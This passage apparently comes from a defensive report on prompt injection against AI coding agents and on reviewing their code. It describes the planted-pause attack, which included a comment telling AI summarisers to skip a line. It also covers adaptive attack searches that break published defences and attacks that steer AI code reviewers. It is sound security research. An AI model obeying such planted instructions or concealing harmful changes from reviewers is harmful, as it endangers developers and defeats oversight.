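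Self-checking is well suited to catching flaws that an agent introduces by mistake. When Sun and colleagues showed agents their own vulnerable code and asked them to look for bugs, the agents identified the flaw 69.9 percent of the time on average. They had the knowledge to avoid many of these flaws but didn't use it while writing the code. A static analyser's warning can also prompt an agent to recheck its code.

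Checks run while the agent is working offer less protection if an attacker controls the agent. A hijacked agent can respond to a warning by rewriting the harmful code until the tool no longer flags it, or by adding a comment that makes the tool skip a line. The project therefore has to run the checks again after the agent has finished, with settings the agent can't change. Code from GitHub's agent must pass any checks a repository requires before merging, but the repository's administrators have to set them up.

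### The five-minute pause, check by check

NVIDIA's pull request shows how these checks cope with harm that an attacker asked for. In simplified form, Codex made this change instead of updating the greeting:

```
+ import "time"
+ // (comment asking AI summarisers to leave out the next line)
+ time.Sleep(5 * time.Minute)
```

NVIDIA didn't run the pull request through a set of merge checks, so the results below follow from how each check works:

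| Check | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret scanning | Pass | The change contains no key or password |
| Dependency review | Pass | The malicious library was already in the project, and the time library comes with Go |
| Package name check | Pass | Every package exists |
| Static analysis for vulnerabilities | Pass | The length of the pause is fixed, so no untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation |
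| Existing unit tests | Probably pass | Unit tests usually call individual functions and don't start the whole program |
| Test of the requested greeting | Fail | Codex left the old greeting in place |
| Isolated run with a monitor | Pass, unless it records time | The program contacts nobody and writes no unusual file |
| Test with a time limit | Fail | The program takes five minutes to print one line |
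| Comparison of the diff with the request | Fail | Nothing in the request calls for a pause |

The first four checks pass because a pause isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense. Programs pause for good reasons, such as waiting before they retry a failed connection. A project could catch this change with very little effort by adding a rule against long pauses at the start of a program. But the rule would catch little else, and an attacker could avoid it by slowing the program down with a pointless calculation instead.

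A test of the greeting would fail only because NVIDIA's instructions told Codex to ignore the developer's request. An attacker who wanted the change to survive would have Codex add both the requested greeting and the pause. The developer would then see the correct greeting after the pause, and a test that only compared the output would pass. Even a test that started the whole program might just seem slow, because Go's test tool lets a run continue for ten minutes by default before stopping it.

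A time limit closes that gap. The test starts the finished program and fails if the greeting doesn't appear within a few seconds. The program normally finishes almost at once, so the limit can be long enough to avoid false alarms on a busy machine. Smaller delays are much harder to catch. The delay from the timing flaw in the Django example could be smaller than the normal variation between two runs, and finding it would take many measurements.

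A person or a model can review the diff without knowing in advance what to measure, though the planted comment is meant to influence a model. The reviewer has to read the diff itself, because Codex's summary describes the change the developer asked for.

None of these checks would necessarily lead back to the library. Git wasn't tracking the new AGENTS.md file, and Codex had instructions to submit only the pause, so a rule that protects instruction files in pull requests would have had no such file to examine. To find the cause, an investigator would have to run the program with Codex's settings in place and notice that it wrote the file.

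### Which checks to run first and which should block

A sensible order starts with checks that take seconds and ends with those that need a running program or a person's time. Not every warning should stop a merge. A block makes sense when the check is rarely wrong or when a missed problem would do serious damage, and a person can decide the rest:

| Order | Check | Block the merge | Ask a person |
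|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secret scanning, before the push | A key that still works | A string that only resembles a key |
| 2 | Dependencies and package names | Known malware, or a name that doesn't exist | Any other new package |
| 3 | Changed files | None automatically | Changes to tests, build scripts or instruction files |
| 4 | Static analysis | A new, severe finding with a complete path from source to sink | Less severe or less certain findings |
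| 5 | Protected tests in an isolated build | A failed build, a failed test or a missed time limit | A new test |
| 6 | Monitoring of that build | A connection to a forbidden address | Unusual files, programs or running times |
| 7 | Attack tests for sensitive features | A successful attack | An attack with an unclear result |

The order saves computing time only if the pipeline stops at the first failure. If developers' waiting time matters more, the pipeline can run most of the checks at once. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent's validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026) attributes the speed-up to this change. Secret scanning should come first in either case, since a later check can't undo a leak.

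Static analysis is often the first check that people find too slow. GitHub lets administrators turn off individual tools and gives a long CodeQL run as a possible reason. A project with slow scans could analyse only the changed code before each merge and the whole repository overnight. That would delay some findings, because a change in one file can create a vulnerable path through another file.

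Attack tests take a lot of work, mainly because someone has to write them. Von Arx and colleagues cut the human work for a new BaxBench application from about three hours to 15 minutes of checking, plus less than $4 in model fees and about two hours of computing. Those applications are small, so a company with a large product would probably need more time and money. It could start with the features that handle passwords, payments or uploaded files.

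Someone will occasionally have to override a block, for instance when a scanner flags a test key as a real one. Neither the agent nor the developer who gave it the task should do this, and the project should record the reason. The pipeline also has to merge exactly the version it checked, so if the agent pushes another commit after the last check, even to correct a spelling mistake, the checks have to run again.

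## Does a low measured attack rate hold against an attacker who adapts?

Checks on generated code matter less if attackers almost never hijack the agent. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode, so this may be true of those models, but the testers had tuned their attacks on an older model. An attacker who can test an attack on the current model, see why it failed and revise it might do much better. Most defences from 2025 failed against attackers who worked this way. There is less evidence on the newest models, and its results are more mixed.

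### What a success rate measures

To measure an attack success rate, testers pair a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as summarising a web page and leaking a key. They plant hostile text where the agent will read it, run the agent, and check whether it did what the attacker wanted. They can do this in several ways, which answer different questions:

- With a fixed test set, they try each prepared attack once. This shows how well the agent resists known attacks, and it is a good way to compare two versions of a product.
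- With repeated attempts, they count how often an attacker gets through at least once.
- With an adaptive attack, they find out whether someone who revises the text in response to the defence can eventually make it work.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" for two different kinds of attacker. One knows how the defence works, and the other refines an attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. A test can include either without the other.

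Repetition makes a big difference. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

For a 0.5 percent chance per attempt, this gives about 39 percent over 100 attempts and about 92 percent over 500.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 0.5 percent is an average over 200 scenarios, and the attacker always wins one and always loses the other 199. Repeating the attacks would then gain nothing. Actual results usually fall between this extreme and full independence. In the graphical interface tests of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, the single-attempt success rate was 17.8 percent, so independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded within 200 tries. The attacker succeeded in only 78.6 percent of cases, and every attempt failed in the rest. Learning makes repetition more effective,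 because an attacker who understands why one attempt failed has a better chance with the next.

Anyone can install Claude Code or Codex, so an attacker can also test attacks privately on their own machine. The targeted project may then receive only the version that worked in those tests.

An attack's true success rate can be above zero even if a test finds no successes. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which the test would still have a 5 percent chance of finding none. For 720 independent attempts, solving (1 − *p*)^720 = 0.05 gives the limit of about 0.4 percent already mentioned for Trajectory Labs' test. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, 3 divided by 72 gives a higher limit of about 4 percent. Even at the lower limit of 0.4 percent per attempt, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would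 have a more than 85 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Neither limit covers kinds of attack that the testers didn't try. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that omitting a technique from a test can overstate an agent's robustness, no matter how well the attacker adapts the techniques that are included. It recommends reporting the number of techniques tested along with the success rate, but notes that researchers haven't yet agreed on what counts as a different technique.

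### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence on adaptive attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

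All the attacks followed the same cycle. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, keeps the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to choose better words.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures.
- Search has a language model rewrite earlier attempts after it receives the target's responses.
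- Human attackers revise their own texts by trial and error.

They used search for most of the injection defences, on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares it with one standard attack that comes with the benchmark:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
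|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times, since those calls must have come from the text the agent read.

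The GPT-5 Mini results show the weakness of a fixed test most clearly. The standard attack never worked, even with no defence, so it couldn't distinguish a good defence from a useless one. The search succeeded in about half to four fifths of the scenarios. Successful searches typically needed few queries, with a median between 13 and 110 depending on the model and defence.

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent, which the search raised to 96 percent. Attacks succeeded in every case the researchers tried against StruQ, another training method, and Data Sentinel, which tests incoming text with a hidden key. Of the two jailbreak defences, RPO failed 98 percent of the time and Circuit Breakers 100 percent.

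The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded to their texts. In the MELON challenge, fewer than 2.5 percent of submissions succeeded against each of the six models. But at least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the researchers also gave to the automated search, which succeeded in 69 percent of them. A defence can therefore stop most submissions and still fail in every scenario.

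Rates per submission also depend on who is submitting. In another challenge, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.8 percent succeeded against the same model protected by PromptGuard. The two sets of submissions probably differed in the skill and persistence behind them, since a detector is unlikely to have made the agent that much easier to hijack. Nasr and colleagues warn that some contestants sent large numbers of weak attempts.

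These results are strong evidence against relying on a detector or a special prompt, though the models date from 2025, the tasks didn't involve programming, and the search used the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not have. The researchers also left out CaMeL and similar systems, whose fixed plans would have defeated the attack in most of the chosen scenarios. Adaptation therefore helps an attacker much more against defences that have to recognise an attack than against those that remove the agent's ability to carry it out.

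### The survey's 85 percent

Maloyan and Namiot's January 2026 survey of 78 studies is inconsistent about what its 85 percent figure measures. The abstract gives a success rate of more than 85 percent for adaptive attacks against state-of-the-art defences, but in the conclusion, 85 percent is the share of identified attacks that compromise at least one major platform.

The two figures measure very different things. An attack that fails against four coding agents and works once on a fifth counts fully towards the second figure, although its success rate could be tiny. The second figure appears to come from MCPSecBench, a benchmark of 17 types of attack on agents that use MCP servers.

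The survey's main table of adaptive results covers six defences, with attack success rates from 78 to 93 percent. The average is about 86 percent, but two are below 85. The survey credits the table to Nasr and colleagues, but the numbers don't match theirs. For example, the table lists 89 percent for PIGuard, while their highest result for that defence was 71 percent. Two of the six defences, TaskTracker and an instruction detector, are not among the 12 they tested.

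The survey's account of AIShellJack, the study of poisoned rule files, has a similar problem. According to the survey, data theft succeeded most often, at 84 percent, and attempts to gain a lasting foothold least often, at 41 percent. In the original study, those figures were the highest and lowest rates across codebases, editors and models. In Cursor's Auto mode, attempts to send data out succeeded least often.

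Maloyan and Namiot didn't repeat any of the experiments they surveyed, so they couldn't correct errors in their sources or add independent evidence for the results. They also warn that published attacks may be a biased sample.

Pooling such different studies would be misleading even if their numbers were accurate. If attacks succeeded in 900 of 1,000 attempts on an old model in one study and in 2 of 100 attempts on a new model in another, the pooled rate would be 82 percent, which describes neither model. A meaningful average would require studies with comparable agents, goals and numbers of attempts, and the same definition of success.

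Researchers have repeatedly found that a defence that stops most known attacks does much worse once an attacker adapts to it. These findings are a good reason to distrust a low attack rate from a fixed test, but they don't measure how likely an attacker is to hijack a particular coding agent.

### More training attacks, but not more protection

If fixed tests make models look safer than they are, developers could collect many successful attacks and train models on them. He et al. found that a larger collection may not lead to a safer model.

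Researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for the other copy.

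Those rates come from a small comparison, with 19 and 11 tasks hijacked out of 40. If the tasks were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be roughly 33 to 63 percent and 16 to 43 percent, which overlap. But the researchers chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the untrained model, so the rates overstate how often an average task would fail. They repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. The larger collection did worse in three of the four settings, but apart from the 19-to-11 result, the differences were only one or two tasks.

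The proposed explanation is still plausible. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already complete, it can earn more reward by rewording the trick than by looking for a new one. The model then trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks. To check this, the researchers measured how well the strategies in each collection could explain a set of unfamiliar attacks. The scores for both tools stopped rising early, although the tools kept adding attacks. The researchers acknowledge that they have not checked the language model that assigned these scores against human judgement.

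The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new strategies and trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. Its results show why a fixed test isn't enough to compare two defences. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, fixed attacks succeeded about 0.5 percent of the time against both PIPETTE and SecOPD, an earlier training method. The researchers then let an automated attacker make about 250 attempts on each of the 40 vulnerable tasks, revising its text as it went. This attacker succeeded on 12 tasks against SecOPD and two against PIPETTE.

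Across three models and two automated attackers, PIPETTE's failure rate under repeated attack ranged from 0 to 10 percent. The highest rate was on gpt-oss-20b, where the attacker had broken 92.5 percent of the tasks before training.

A stronger attacker might do better. The language model that wrote these attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. In this study, the same kind of search succeeded on only 12.5 percent of the tasks against a small version of MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues reached 96 percent against a larger version, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks and allowing up to 800 queries. The smaller MetaSecAlign's limited abilities may explain part of the gap, since an agent that struggles with its user's tasks will also struggle with an attacker's.

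The study also shows that the agent finishes fewer tasks under attack when PromptGuard discards the tool results it flags. Averaged over five fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, the agent finished 44 percent of its tasks with no defence, 26 percent with PromptGuard and 58 percent with PIPETTE. Without an attack, it finished 64 percent with PromptGuard, slightly more than with no defence. A team that tested the detector only on harmless data would therefore miss the drop.

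### Attacks on auto mode and a challenge that nobody won

In August 2026, Johann Rehberger and veganmosfet (*Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, 2026) separately reported small samples of runs in which Claude Code, in auto mode, executed an attacker's code.

Small samples limit these claims, as they do Anthropic's. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes samples of five runs each. Rehberger's claimed success rate of 80 percent would then mean four successes in five runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 28 to 99 percent. But even one success shows that the attack can work, and other attackers could reuse it.

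According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative". It described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, which it doesn't expect to stop a determined attacker who combines steps that each look harmless. It considers operating system isolation and control of outgoing network traffic to be the real security boundary. This position is far more cautious than Cat Wu's earlier claim, and closer to the case for limiting what an agent can reach. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic didn't answer The Register's questions and hadn't addressed the finding publicly.

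People also disagree about whether Rehberger's attack was a prompt injection. The Next Web presents it as another case of an agent following what it reads. But a commenter on the discussion site Lobste.rs objected that the model never obeyed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", because the agent's environment caused the harm.

If he is right, the attack doesn't contradict the result of zero in 720, which was about injections. It still shows how little that result covers, because the developer loses control of the machine either way. A separate attack fits the definition better. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes its July demonstration against Claude Code and Codex as prompt injection, and lists Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode among the configurations that ran the attacker's code. Sonnet 5 was one of the three models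 with no failures in Trajectory Labs' test.

A public challenge earlier in the year had a much more reassuring result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email a test assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few added rules against revealing credentials or running commands in response to an email. Willison reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret. If the attempts were independent and equally skilled, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.05 percent per attempt. They were probably neither, because many participants must have tried similar ideas.

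The challenge is good evidence that training has made casual attacks much harder, and Willison says it matches his own experience. He still advises against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might have succeeded.

The assistant was also easier to protect than a coding agent because it could refuse every command that arrived by email, while a coding agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads. In the broader LivePI benchmark, attacks on the same model succeeded 10.7 percent of the time.

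### A test that could settle the question

A convincing test would need testers outside the vendors' control who publish every result. They would know how the defence works, watch the agent's tool calls, and revise their attacks after each failure. Human attackers and automated search succeed in different cases, so the test should include both.

The number of scenarios matters as much as the number of attempts. If no attack succeeds, about 300 independent scenarios would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 1 percent, and about 3,000 would put it at 0.1 percent. The testers could allow 500 attempts on each scenario and report the share of scenarios they had broken after 1, 10, 100 and 500 attempts.

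The scenarios should cover real programming work, with hostile text in issues, instruction files, dependencies and tool results. An attack should count as successful if it results in altered code, a leaked key or a harmful command, whether or not the model obeyed an instruction. The testers should run the model alone, then add the action classifier and the sandbox one at a time to measure what each contributes.

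Help Net Security suggests that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered, how well the agent resisted hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its job. A published test could report all three.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Three hundred scenarios with 500 attempts each would take up to 150,000 runs for every product and setting. He and colleagues limited their repeated attacks to 40 tasks because covering all 420 could have taken 209,160 runs for each defence. Coding sessions are also often longer than the office tasks they used. To reduce the number of runs, a test could give every scenario ten attempts and only a random sample the full 500.

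If the attackers broke many scenarios, teams would have to assume that a persistent outsider can hijack their agents, however low the published rate. If they broke almost none, a team could reasonably let an agent work unattended on tasks where a rare failure would be easy to repair. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and the team would have to test again after adopting a new model or changing the harness.

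## Can human or AI reviewers catch what a hijacked agent does?

If a persistent attacker can sometimes hijack a coding agent, a project needs a way to notice. A person or a model can approve each command while the agent works, and can review the finished code before the project merges it. An approval covers one command and often comes in the middle of other work, while a code review covers a whole change and can take most of an hour. In the largest study available, people did very badly at approving commands. They do better at reviewing code, but mainly when they know what to look for.

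### Approving commands one at a time

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

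The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's totals give the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

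The study has several weaknesses. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, so a developer with years of work on the same machine might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The commands were "clearly dangerous", the kind of action Anthropic built the classifier to block, and Anthropic doesn't list them. A command that looks like routine setup, as in the 0DIN demonstration, could get past both a person and the classifier. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

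The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's launch test suggests that auto mode didn't do this, since it blocked 0.4 percent of harmless calls there, but that test used different commands and an earlier version. A fair score would need both error rates from the same sessions.

Even so, only a very large bias could reverse a gap of more than 75 percentage points. Real use gives weaker evidence in the same direction. The 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts doesn't measure how many dangerous commands get through, but Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A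 model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode.

Claude Code's users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of them, which suggests that their attention depends on what they are asked to approve. A plan describes the work in terms a developer cares about, and it comes up much less often than a permission prompt. But developers can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well they detect attacks. The agent may also write its plan before it reads the hostile text, and the plan would then look normal. A later reviewer could still compare the agent's actions with the plan.

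### What people notice in finished code

Code reviewers have more time and context, but they often don't look for security problems. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 developers to review a change with two planted vulnerabilities. One exposed sensitive user data in an error message. The other protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Some participants received no special instructions, while others learned that the researchers were interested in security:

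| Instructions | Found the exposed data | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Review it for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Two more groups received a security checklist along with the instruction. They did no better than the group with the instruction alone, even when the checklist contained only items relevant to the change under review. Many participants who missed a flaw said they had focused on other aspects, such as readability, or didn't know enough about the subject. One assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

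An ordinary approval is therefore poor evidence that a change is secure. A project can improve on it with very little effort by telling reviewers to look for security problems, but about half of the developers given that instruction still missed the exposed data. Both flaws were also well-known mistakes, and an attacker can choose something less familiar. Each participant reviewed only one change, so the study doesn't show whether the instruction would still work after many reviews.

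Reviewers of an agent's code might need a different instruction, such as to look for anything the user's request doesn't explain. A reviewer following it could notice NVIDIA's five-minute pause without knowing anything about security. Braz and colleagues didn't test such an instruction, and it wouldn't help reviewers find a weakness inside the requested feature.

Giving reviewers an AI review to start from may not help either. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers write 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. Some reviewers worked alone, some started from a review by GPT-4, and some started from a complete list of the faults that the researchers presented as an AI review.

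Reviewers found a median of 50 percent of the planted faults, whether they worked alone or with a GPT-4 review. The GPT-4 reviews contained 42 percent of the faults on average, so developers who received one added very little. They kept 89 percent of the problems it reported and mostly commented on the lines it had pointed to. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers who worked alone. They also took longer, with a mean of 56 minutes instead of 42, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Developers who received a complete list of the planted faults usually reported all of them.

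These were quality problems in programs of 75 to 528 lines, not attacks, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A better AI reviewer would presumably raise the number of faults found, as the complete list did. But reviewers tended to stay near the code the AI commented on, which is a particular problem if an attacker can influence those comments. In one GitInject test, Claude's review called the unsafe token handling appropriate, so a person who started from that review would have had little reason to look there. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI review only after they have finished their own.

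People sometimes stop a harmful change. In an incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, they rejected an agent's malicious pull request.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

Reviewers in controlled studies see one change at a time, but those at a company that uses agents heavily get far more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

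By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the baseline of 21.2 from early 2025. The researchers attribute less than the full increase to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a factor of 1.46. For reviewers, the cause of the increase matters less than its size:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
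| Pull requests across the company | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. About half of all pull requests were still approved without a comment, so the typical reviewer gave twice as many of these approvals each month as before. Reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

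An approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a good change may need no comment. The company's code also didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they didn't measure defects or security incidents. These numbers are especially weak evidence about hijacked agents, because developers undo a change when they notice a problem, and they wouldn't notice a successfully hidden backdoor.

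This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and strong pressure to use them, so other companies may have changed less. The evidence from public repositories is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop or work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI, and this rate held steady. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so much of the gap may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat its code.

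Contributors whom the analysis calls "fleet operators" had much lower review rates, at under 30 percent. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in a separate open-source sample, most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who owned little of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although projects usually review unfamiliar contributors more slowly and closely.

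### How well AI reviewers detect vulnerabilities

AI review is filling much of this gap, so its error rates matter. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, gave six models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. The researchers asked about each file in five ways. The table compares a neutral request with one that firmly asserted that the code was free of the vulnerability in question:

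| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Fixed files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, told safe | Fixed files flagged, told safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
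| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

With the neutral request, most models flagged nearly everything. A 97 percent detection rate is of little use if the model also flags 96 percent of the fixed files, because someone would still have to check almost every file.

The models' explanations were more useful than their verdicts. When the researchers compared the explanations with the real fixes, they found that Opus 4.5 had identified the actual vulnerability in 54.0 percent of its detections and Sonnet 4.5 in 42.4 percent, so Opus found about 52 percent of all the vulnerabilities and Sonnet about 41 percent. In a sample of 240 apparent false alarms on fixed files, a quarter pointed to a different, genuine bug. For Opus the share was 57.5 percent. If the sample is representative, Opus's false-alarm rate on fixed files would fall from 88 to about 37 percent.

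When assured that the code was safe, GPT-4o-mini flagged almost nothing. The two newer Claude models also flagged fewer vulnerable files, but a larger share of their explanations was correct, so by the same calculation they identified at least as many real vulnerabilities as they had without the assurance. The main effect on them was fewer unfounded alarms. Counting flags alone would therefore overstate how much the assurance harmed their reviews.

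All six models are older than the ones in current products, and each received one isolated file. A reviewing agent can usually search the rest of the project and look up earlier changes. Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested such agents, using pull requests that reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities into copies of 20 real projects. When the description only listed the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit, a specialised review tool, rejected 13 of 16. The researchers traced CodeRabbit's three misses to a bug in its software.

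These results are much better than those for isolated files, but the task favoured the reviewer. Each project's history contained the original fix, so the reviewing agent could discover that the pull request undid it. A hijacked agent that adds a new weakness leaves no such clue. Every pull request was also harmful, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate.

### Whether the text around the code sways an AI reviewer

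An attacker who controls an agent can influence the description and comments as well as the code. Crude attempts to exploit this mostly fail. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried 264 pull requests with fixed claims, for example that an expert had written the code or that it was correct. Only one result improved for the attacker, and it didn't hold up in five repeat runs. Such claims could also backfire. Claude Code accepted one harmful change with a plain description but rejected the same change when it was described as adding the protection it removed.

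Attacks succeeded much more often when the researchers let a language model revise the descriptions after each rejection. The tools eventually approved 32 of the 33 harmful changes. With the descriptions, commit messages and code comments removed, the tools again rejected every harmful change they had rejected at the start.

The same defence would suit an agent's pull requests, but the reviewer also needs to know the purpose of a change to notice that part of it doesn't belong. The harness can supply the user's original request, which a hijacked agent didn't write. The reviewer can judge the code against that request before reading the agent's own account. But if the request only links to a stranger's issue, the text of that issue is still untrusted.

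Other studies agree that persuasion alone has a limited effect. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) cites an experiment on eight models in which comments arguing that code was safe had no significant overall effect on detection, although they caused 28 individual misses. It also describes a planted comment that made one tool, RepoAudit, drop a real vulnerability in one of three runs. Some tools have a more basic weakness, because they skip files or discard findings when the code contains certain markers, without using the model to decide. The paper recommends treating everything in the scanned code as data. OpenAI's Codex Security follows this principle and drops a finding only on evidence from the source code.

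Large files can reduce detection more than misleading comments do. In Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception*, a study of AI models that check scripts for malicious behaviour, misleading comments lowered detection to 53 percent at worst. For files over 3 megabytes, detection fell to between 12 and 18 percent regardless of the comments. Cloudflare explains that a few malicious lines are hard to find in a large amount of harmless library code, even when the whole file fits into the model's context. Few pull requests are that large, but the result is another reason to keep an agent's changes small and to review bundled libraries separately.

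In July 2026, the ASSET Research Group disclosed Ghostcommit, an attack that hides instructions in an image. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the attack showed that such instructions can mislead AI code reviewers and later steer a coding agent.

### Which tasks suit people and which suit models

Models are the better choice for checking routine commands. An agent can propose hundreds in a session, and the classifier's catch rate didn't fall as the prompts added up. Asking a person about each one adds little protection and uses up attention they need elsewhere. Human review is still worthwhile for rare commands with serious consequences, and Anthropic still recommends it for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A good approval prompt for such a command would explain what the command would change and why the agent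 proposed it, and would appear rarely enough that the developer doesn't expect it to be harmless.

Once code is written, a model can check every change for known kinds of vulnerability. It should report the specific fault and the lines responsible, because if it flags nearly every file, a reviewer learns almost nothing from the flag alone. Its approval shouldn't be enough to merge a change to sensitive code, since an attacker who can install the same tool can test attacks on it beforehand.

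Human reviewers are most useful for questions that depend on knowledge outside the code, such as unwritten rules about who may see customers' addresses. A developer may know that the company has rejected a library, or that nobody asked for a change to the login page. A project can use this knowledge well by giving reviewers fewer changes, telling them what to look for, and holding back the AI's comments until they have written their own.

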